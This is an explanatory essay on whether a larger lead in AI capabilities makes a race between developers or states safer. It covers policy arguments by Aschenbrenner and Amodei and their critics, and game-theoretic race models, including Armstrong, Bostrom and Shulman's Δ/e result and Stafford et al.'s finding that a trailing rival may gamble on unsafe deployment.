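# Does a larger lead in AI capabilities make a race safer?

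## The claim and the assumptions it rests on

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the two governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. Many people who study or run these projects think the competition adds to the danger, because a less careful rival may overtake a developer that takes the time to test a powerful system. A common view is that a larger lead makes the race safer, because a developer or country far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing first place.

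Suppose two developers, in separate races, each discover a fault in their newest system that takes six months to fix. The first developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops to fix the fault and the rival keeps going, the rival will be four months ahead when the repairs end. The second developer is two years ahead, so it can stop for six months and still lead by eighteen months. It clearly has more room to be careful, but it is less clear whether it will use that room, or whether anyone else will be safer if it does.

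The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI at a given time, and a laggard is one that is behind but still competing. A lead is the time a laggard needs to reach the leader's present level.

### The argument in steps

1. Safety costs time or performance. A developer that tests for longer, or moves computers from building a stronger system to studying the one it has, gives up some speed or capability. This sacrifice is the safety-performance tradeoff.
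2. A leader that fears a rival will overtake it skimps on safety.
3. A wider lead reduces that fear.
4. The leader spends the slack on safety.
5. No other danger grows enough to cancel the gain.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) questions even the first step. He suggests that a steadier pace may slow the United States little or not at all, because accidents also cause delays (OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release). To the extent that he is right, a developer needs less of a lead to take care without falling behind.

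The second step depends on how much the competitors mind losing to each other. Enmity is how bad a competitor thinks its rival's safe win would be, compared with a shared disaster. A shared disaster is an accident or loss of control that harms every competitor, whoever caused it. Enmity is 0 if the competitor considers its rival's safe win as good as its own, and 1 if it considers that win as bad as the disaster.

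An invented example shows how enmity and the lead work together. Two developers run level. A careful developer builds a safe system. A hasty one finishes sooner, but its system has a 30% chance of causing a shared disaster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one is hasty, that one wins. Only the winner's system matters. Score a safe win of one's own as 1, a disaster as 0 and the rival's safe win as 1 minus the enmity. With enmity at 0.8, the average scores come out like this:

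| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's score when level | Developer's score when far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In the level race, haste scores better whatever the rival does. So both are hasty and both average 0.42, although they would have averaged 0.60 by both being careful. Two hasty developers are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that is far enough ahead wins either way, so haste only adds risk and it chooses care. Lower enmity helps as well. At 0.4, two careful developers who run level each average 0.80, and a switch to haste would bring either of them only 0.70. (Two hasty developers would still have no reason to switch to care, so low enmity makes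 a careful race possible without guaranteeing one.)

The example supports the claim partly because it is so simple. It assumes that the leader knows for certain that it is far ahead, and that the laggard never finishes, so its haste harms nobody. It also doesn't explain how the leader got ahead.

### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He says a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. He writes that how far the competitors put speed before safety depends on several things, including how close the race is, how many projects take part and how far they share the same aims. A close race corresponds to a short lead, and differing aims correspond to enmity.

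Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a US policy based on this worry in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do AI research themselves and progress becomes very fast. During it, he thinks, the leader may have to wait six months for better assurance of safety, or put a large share of its computing power into alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend). He argues that with a two-month lead over China, the United States would have no margin for either and would almost certainly race on, while with a two-year lead it could give up part of its lead to do either. Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty in a tight race, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He wants the United States to offer China a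 deal only once an American win is clear. The United States would offer a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in exchange for rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used nearly the same figures in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would dominate it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case at greater length. It argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant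 to regulate. The paper calls for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and estimates that the two together might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes "pacing", or holding the growth of capabilities to a speed at which safety work can keep up. He wants outside evaluators inside each company first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that the democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies have over Chinese projects. If Chinese projects kept their speed, American companies that were eight months ahead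 could slow by eight months in total, which would use up their lead.

Amodei urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures he has in mind, including limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and better protection against model theft. He believes these could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

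President Donald Trump also wants the lead, but for a different reason. Kumari cites a Reuters report in which he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has called warnings about safety a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. He and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, but they disagree about the fourth step of the argument because Trump opposes using any of the lead to slow down.

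Commentators in China see the call to slow down as a way for the leaders to keep their lead. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the American companies want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that common safety rules would slow competitors more than the leaders, because established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits, while newcomers would struggle to. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei on 14 September, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper the global governance of AI.

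A Chinese state newspaper has its own interest in making this charge, but critics outside China make it too. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, called the same proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the rules it wants for its own protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. These suspicions don't refute the argument about leads, since a self-interested person can be right, but they matter for enmity. A laggard that thinks the leader talks about safety in order to stay on top has less reason to accept a safe win by the leader.

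Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used the Chinese threat to argue for military contracts and against regulation, and says the race story may misrepresent China's aims for AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* says the confidence of Anthropic's paper is unfounded. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring that contest about, which would mean that people who call for a lead to make the race safer are also intensifying it.

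### Lead in what, and over whom

A lead in time is different from a gap in capability. The gap is the distance between leader and laggard on some scale of capability, and converting it into months requires an estimate of how fast the laggard is improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attempts such a conversion for one input, computing power, estimating that ten times as much gives a lead of about one to two years, or half to one full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation).

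When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Aschenbrenner writes that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones. This is a problem for the argument, because the leader's room for caution depends on time, while the rival's alarm depends more on what the leader's systems can do to it. If a repair takes six months and AI doesn't speed it up, a four-month lead might be too short to finish the repair but still large enough, in capability, to frighten the rival.

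A country can also lead in one aspect of AI while trailing in another. Bauschard observes that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would count only differences that change what one side can do to the other, and he asks whether such an advantage survives countermeasures and the next model release. Anthropic ranks the intelligence of models first but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. Parrack estimates that the American lead is a few months in research and several years in computing power. A country could use up its research lead on a slowdown and still keep its lead in computing power.

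Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. No such law binds the United States and China. Amodei said he was relatively skeptical of cooperation between the two countries, though he thought it worth trying.

A country's lead is easily confused with a company's lead. An American company that is a year ahead of every Chinese developer may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so its managers still have reason to hurry. A national lead gives companies time to be careful only if something makes them slow down together, so Aschenbrenner's two-year lead over China would not by itself make any American laboratory more careful. Amodei's second step, coordination within the democracies, is meant to make companies slow down together, though he admits that some forms of it are legally difficult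 and need government support.

### What else has to be true

The leader has to know how long its lead is. If it cannot tell two months from two years, it may act as if it had only two months. The evidence is poor because developers keep secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that the usual estimates rely on public release dates, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months. An apparent lead can also shrink quickly. Aschenbrenner recalls that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google in late 2022, but that Google was a serious competitor again a year and a half later.

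The leader has to want to use the lead for safety, rather than for something else, such as profit or a still longer lead. The same *Situational Awareness* chapter that recommends a two-year lead for safety says that a couple of years would give complete military dominance. A government with that option might find it more attractive than a six-month delay. The fifth step is also doubtful here, since concentrated power is one of the dangers that a longer lead could increase. Kumari reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names concentrated power and loss of control over AI systems as two major risks.

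The claim also assumes that developers can use the extra time to improve safety. Amodei thinks the slowdown others proposed in 2023 made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right in both cases, a developer that uses up its lead too early gains little safety.

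The leader must also keep enough of its lead while it slows down. A rival that steals a model or copies the methods behind it can eliminate much of a lead very quickly, and Parrack says that the leading American companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state. But a laggard often advances by drafting, which means using the leader's outputs, published methods or proven ideas to make progress more easily. When the leader slows down, the laggard has less to draft from and slows as well, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people expect. The budget in Amodei's essay may therefore be larger than it looks, or theft may eliminate it before the leader can use it.

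The claim also assumes that the laggard will not become more reckless or hostile as it falls behind, but a growing lead could convince it that it is running out of time to act. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gets permanently ahead. He proposes offering China a deal once an American win is clear, partly to prevent such sabotage. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China's leaders could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AI of general human ability.

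A careful leader protects everyone only if the danger comes mainly from the leader's own systems. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt this, though not as an objection to its own case. As of 2025, only three of thirteen top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose its examples, but if they are typical, the developers behind the leader have the weakest safeguards. A longer lead would still help by giving the leader more time to build defences before the laggard's systems become dangerous. But this is a separate argument, which would hold even if the leader took no extra care with its own systems.

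The last assumption is that the leader did not gain its lead by rushing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. A developer that gains six months by skipping six months of tests has no more time for safety than before, and its system is untested. Amodei favours export controls because they lengthen the lead by slowing the adversary. They don't take time away from the leader's safety work, but they do give the laggard a grievance. Trying to get a long lead can therefore reduce safety even if having one increases it, so proof that developers with long leads are careful would not show that a developer should rush to get one.

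## Models in which a wider gap makes the leader safer

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. When they all know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its capability gap over the second team, until the leader is completely safe. In this model, the result strongly supports the claim that a larger lead makes a race safer.

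### How the gap sets the leader's safety

Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's system matters. That system works safely with probability s and causes a shared disaster with probability 1 − s. As in the earlier example, a team's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is the enmity.

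Call the capability gap between the top two teams Δ (delta), and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To draw level, the second team has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and if it goes a hair lower it wins. A win on those terms is worth s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its system works. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

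If the leader's level of caution is above Δ/e, the second team gains by overtaking it. So the leader chooses Δ/e, capped at 1, and wins.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.6 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.2. It would accept the resulting disaster risk of over 80%, because it considers a safe win by the leader as bad as a disaster. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the second team could match its score only by building a system that is certain to cause a disaster. The leader then wins, with a disaster risk of 70%.

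If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of 0.6. The second team could still overtake the leader with a safety of 0.3, but it has no reason to, because it already expects a payoff of 0.3 (half of 0.6) if the leader wins.

| Capability gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
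| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the gap. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader is completely safe, so a wider gap doesn't make it any safer.

The limit matters for the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope for. The gap is in the same units as safety, so a gap of 1 equals the whole cost of complete safety. Suppose that cost is six months of work and that both teams advance at the same steady speed. A two-month lead is then a gap of one third, and at the highest enmity the leader's safety is only one third. A six-month lead is enough for complete safety, and a two-year lead is no better. If enmity is 0.5, three months are enough. (Armstrong and colleagues don't convert capability into months, and real leads shrink and grow, so a developer might still want a margin.)

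Lowering enmity doesn't always make teams safer, though. If two teams are exactly level, the gap is 0 and so is the safety of both, at any enmity above 0. In the earlier example of a careful and a hasty developer, low enmity allowed two level developers to stay careful because haste meant a single large jump in risk. Here a team can win by making a tiny cut to its safety, so the two teams keep undercutting each other until neither has any safety left.

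Armstrong and colleagues calculate average risks by drawing each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ (mu) equally likely. A large μ means that teams differ a lot in capability compared with how much safety slows them down. When μ and e are both 1 and everyone knows all the capabilities, the average disaster risk is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which here is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

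### Sharing the prize

A given lead provides more safety when enmity is lower, so competitors could try to reduce enmity instead of widening the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out the effect of one such measure, a pledge by every developer to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The pledge makes losing the race less bad for a developer, because part of the winner's profits goes to causes that the loser also values.

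Suppose the developers pledge half the prize and regard the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues' formula then reduces an enmity of 1 to an effective enmity of about 0.56. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54. Without the pledge, the leader would need a gap of 0.54, nearly twice as wide, to be that safe.

Bova and colleagues find that developers often do better with such a pledge, especially when the competition is most dangerous. But they recognise that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt enforcement of its promise. A pledge of profits would probably also do less for governments than for companies, because a government that fears domination by its rival needs a share of power or a believable promise of safety more than it needs money. In the model, an offer like the one Aschenbrenner would make to China does the most good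 before a win is clear, while the gap is still smaller than the enmity.

### When the leader can't see the gap

The Δ/e result depends on every team knowing the others' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability. Each team then bases its safety level on its own capability, so a wider gap doesn't in itself make the leader more careful. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A leader at 0.9 therefore chooses 0.45 whether its rival is at 0.6 or 0.1. If both teams knew each other's capability, the leader would choose 0.3 against a rival at 0.6 and 0.8 against a rival at 0.1.

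In a third version, teams don't even know their own capability. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. All teams now choose the same safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and the team gains s × e by winning. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives a safety of μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

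The formulas for the three versions give these average disaster risks:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Complete ignorance is the safest in every row, which fits poorly with the claim. A leader has reason to be more careful only if it knows that it is far ahead, but when teams know each other's capabilities, close competitors also know that they are close, and they cut their safety drastically. Other conditions determine whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, full knowledge is safer, because even a moderate gap is enough to make the leader careful. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of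 2, full knowledge is more dangerous, because a team takes big risks whenever a rival is close, however strong they both are. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only when it is weak, and it then wins only if every other team is weak too.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped that assumption. In their race between two states, a higher score only makes a win more likely, and how much more likely depends on a parameter m, the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins about 62% of the time when m is 5 and about 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score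 becomes certain to win and the leader's safety is Δ/e, as in the 2013 model.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state has little reason to cut safety if doing so barely changes its chance of winning. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

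The reason is that public knowledge does most of its damage in close races, and luck matters most in those. When two states know they are level in a decisive race, a small cut in safety changes the winner. Once luck plays a larger part, the same cut achieves much less, so both states quickly become more careful. A state that can't see its rival expects the rival to be some distance away, so a little luck hardly changes its choice. (A race in which states don't know even their own capability is still at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own, whatever the decisiveness.)

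This qualifies the result about ignorance. If decisiveness (m) is low, publishing capabilities lets a state that is far behind see that cutting corners won't help it, without setting off an all-out race between states that are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end or in a well-understood field. On that view, if more computing power reliably produces better AI, the race should be decisive. Public capability scores would then be reassuring only if they showed a wide gap.

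### Paying for one competitor's lead

In these models, chance determines each developer's capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead asked what happens if a government or someone else gives one developer an advantage by making its computing power cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and a disaster harms every developer.

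A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can win while maintaining a high level of safety. This fits the idea behind the two-year lead, but a smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous. As the subsidy grows, safety first falls and then recovers, unless safety gets harder to achieve only slowly as performance rises.

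Part of the reason is that a developer with cheaper computing power buys more performance as well as more safety work. Jensen and colleagues use a parameter θ (theta) for how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance increases. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If the developer doubles the computing power it spends on each, the odds that its system is safe rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. The rival may also cut its own safety work to keep up.

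The two models give different results for small leads. With the formula Δ/e, every increase in the gap makes the leader safer until it is completely safe. In the subsidy model, a government that can pay for only a modest advantage may do better to pay for none. The authors warn against using intuitions from extreme cases to judge moderate ones.

The choice of whom to subsidise also depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one of which got twice as much performance from the same computing power, and halved the price of computing power for one or both. If θ is high, meaning that safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because two closely matched developers would keep cutting safety to compete. At the highest values of θ, no subsidy at all is best. If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest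 in safety even when they are close. Subsidising the stronger one then does harm, because it widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to neglect safety. This harm depends on the weaker developer being able to cause a disaster without winning. If only the winner can cause one, it is better to help the stronger developer in nearly every case.

Jensen and colleagues find that government help for the more careful developer reliably makes a race safer only in a narrow case, when one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does and only the winner could cause a disaster. If one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, helping the less careful one is often better. The careful developer won't cut its safety as much to keep up, while the less careful one feels less pressure and can put more into safety. This weakens the common argument that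 a particular country or company should lead because it cares more about safety, at least when help would give it only a modest advantage.

All of these results are numerical. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues used a program to search for equilibria at many settings and accepted a claim if it held at every setting they tried. They also note that the result about large subsidies does not strictly hold if developers value stronger AI for its own sake. That is a serious limitation, because a developer that wants profit or military power could spend its cheap computing power on more performance even after winning.

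### Fewer competitors and shared discoveries

A leader may also feel less pressure if it has fewer rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

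The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

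Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of companies. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make a race with few companies safer, since they can put some of the money into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This resembles a large subsidy to one developer, but the model is about the number of companies, not the gap between them. Even with only two companies, both still have strong reason to hurry if they are level.

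Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that each developer races harder when there are more developers. But he also describes a race that becomes safer because nobody can lead. In his model, a month's head start raises a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 8%. If every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get a head start. Each would also bear all the danger its own research added, because that research would advance everyone's systems. The companies would then slow down to the pace best for them as a group.

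In Gan's main scenario, that change cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. He admits that real openness falls short of this ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

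Gan's result seems to contradict the formula Δ/e, in which level teams have no safety at all, but the two models differ in what a team can gain by hurrying. In the 2013 model, a level team can win by being very slightly less careful than its rivals. In Gan's ideal case, a company that hurries speeds up all its rivals too, so it gains no advantage. A wide gap makes a leader careful because the leader doesn't need to hurry, but shared discoveries can remove the reason to hurry even when there is no gap.

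### What the models leave out

The teams in the 2013 model each make a single choice, all at the same time. Real developers watch each other for years, and a rival may catch up while the leader pauses. In the model, a lead never runs out, so the leader doesn't have to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more dangerous system. Armstrong and colleagues mention a race over time as a natural refinement, and later models let the leader pause.

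In the 2013 model, the leader also starts with its gap, so no team skips tests to gain one. The second team can respond only by changing its own level of safety. It can't steal the leader's work or attack the leader.

The most doubtful simplification is that the leader always wins and the loser does no harm. In the extreme case where the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues matches the 2013 one, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the enmity. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions. The 2013 model leaves the laggard's safety out of its disaster risk, but it matters if luck sometimes lets the laggard win, or if the laggard's tests can cause a disaster even when it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's choices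 affect the risk, and found that the more they affect it, the more dangerous the race becomes.

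## Models in which a trailing rival takes the risks

In the model that gives the Δ/e result, the laggard loses and does no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets the laggard deploy an unsafe system before the leader has won. It finds that a gap can then be more dangerous than a close race, because the laggard may take a risk that it would avoid if the two were level. This happens only if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have some hope of winning.

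The paper is marked as a preliminary draft. Trager also worked on the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which states compete less if they know they are far apart in capabilities. The two models' results differ mainly because the trailing rival has different options in each.

### Waiting or deploying

Two states compete for a technology that would give a decisive advantage to the first state to use it successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. Each turn, both states choose at the same time whether to deploy the technology or wait. If the race continues, each state below level 3 then has a chance α of moving up a level.

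Full deployment means using the most capable version the state knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also choose partial deployment, which means using a weaker version that it understands better. Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a shared disaster or fail harmlessly. The chance of disaster is δ0 (delta) for full deployment and a lower δ1 for partial deployment. The chance of a harmless failure is σ1 (sigma) for the weaker version and a lower σ2 for the stronger one. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

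One of the paper's charts uses δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01, and lets σ1 vary. With σ1 at 0.86, a single attempt has these chances:

| Knowledge level | Deployment | Win | Disaster | Harmless failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Full | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| 2 | Partial | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | Full | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| 3 | Full | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A laggard at level 1 and a more knowledgeable state that deploys partially each have a 14% chance of ending the race with one attempt. But if the laggard ends it, the result is usually a disaster.

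When both states deploy in the same turn, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss settles the order if the versions are equally strong. The other state gets to try only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

The scores are the same as in the 2013 model, so a rival's safe win is again worth 1 − e. (Stafford and colleagues subtract 1 from every score, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.) They assume that e is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

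### Why a capable laggard gambles

A simplified, one-shot case shows the laggard's reasoning. Suppose it has a single chance to deploy and will certainly lose if it waits. Waiting is then worth 1 − e. Deploying wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ0, and with probability σ1 it fails harmlessly and leaves the laggard to lose anyway. The laggard does better by deploying when

1 − σ1 − δ0 + σ1(1 − e) > 1 − e, which simplifies to e(1 − σ1) > δ0.

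With the numbers in the table and an enmity of 0.9, the left side is 0.126 and the right side is 0.11, so the laggard gambles. It accepts an 11% chance of a shared disaster for a 3% chance of winning because, in its view, a win would be 0.9 better than losing and a disaster only 0.1 worse. At an enmity of 0.5, the left side falls to 0.07 and the laggard waits.

The same calculation shows why a very distant laggard gives up. If the disaster risk stays at 11% and a state's chance of winning shrinks as it falls further behind, a state with an enmity of 0.9 gambles as long as that chance is above about 1.2%, and accepts defeat below that. At an enmity of 0.5, it would need a chance of more than 11% to gamble. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it no longer expects to win safely but still has some chance of winning by taking risks.

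Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are neck and neck have little reason to take a short cut if someone might catch them cheating. A runner far behind gives up, but one who is only somewhat behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

### When a gap is riskier than a tie

In the full game, a laggard that waits might still catch up, so its choice depends on what the leader does. Stafford and colleagues look for a Markov-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each state's choice depends only on the two current knowledge levels, not on past behaviour or promises, and neither state could gain by changing its strategy from any position onward. When a race has several such equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the lowest total risk of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

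They compare a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a tie, in which both states are at level 2. Their Proposition 2 applies if δ1 is low enough, δ0 is in an intermediate range, and α is either low enough or high enough. There is then a threshold τ (tau), somewhere between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, which separates three cases:

- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is riskier than the tie.
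- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie is riskier than the gap.
- If e(1 − σ1) is 2δ1 or less, neither carries any risk.

The lower limit comes from the choice facing two level states. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing the race, for an average loss of e/2. A partial deployment has a 1 − σ1 chance of ending the race and avoiding that loss, but it adds a disaster risk of δ1, so it is worthwhile only if e(1 − σ1)/2 exceeds δ1. Below that limit, both states wait until one has mastered the technology.

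In the middle range, a laggard deploys only if it catches up, and then both states deploy partially, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous, as supporters of a large lead would expect. Above τ, the laggard deploys while it is still behind, at the higher risk δ0. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance at the lower risk δ1, so closing the gap makes the race safer.

Solving the model with the chart's settings and σ1 = 0.86 gives the total risk of disaster over the whole race:

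| Enmity | e(1 − σ1) | Disaster risk from a gap | Disaster risk from a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79, almost the same level as in the one-shot case. The levels are so close because knowledge grows very slowly here. The leader deploys every turn with a 13% chance of winning, while the laggard has only a 1% chance per turn of learning enough to catch up. A laggard that waits will therefore almost certainly lose.

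At these settings, the benefit of a gap is small over most of the middle range, but the harm above the threshold is large. Both sizes would differ at other settings, and the comparison assumes that the states find the safest equilibrium. Lowering enmity is a more reliable way to reduce the risk than changing the gap, since Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity either increases the risk or has no effect.

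### The leader deploys early

A reckless rival gives the leader a reason to hurry that the Δ/e model leaves out. If the leader waits for a safer version, the laggard may cause a disaster that harms them both. Deploying early is also risky, but it may end the race before that happens. In the chart's equilibria, the leader deploys partially or not at all when the laggard holds back, and partially or fully when the laggard gambles. A lead may therefore not make the leader more cautious, even if it wants to be careful.

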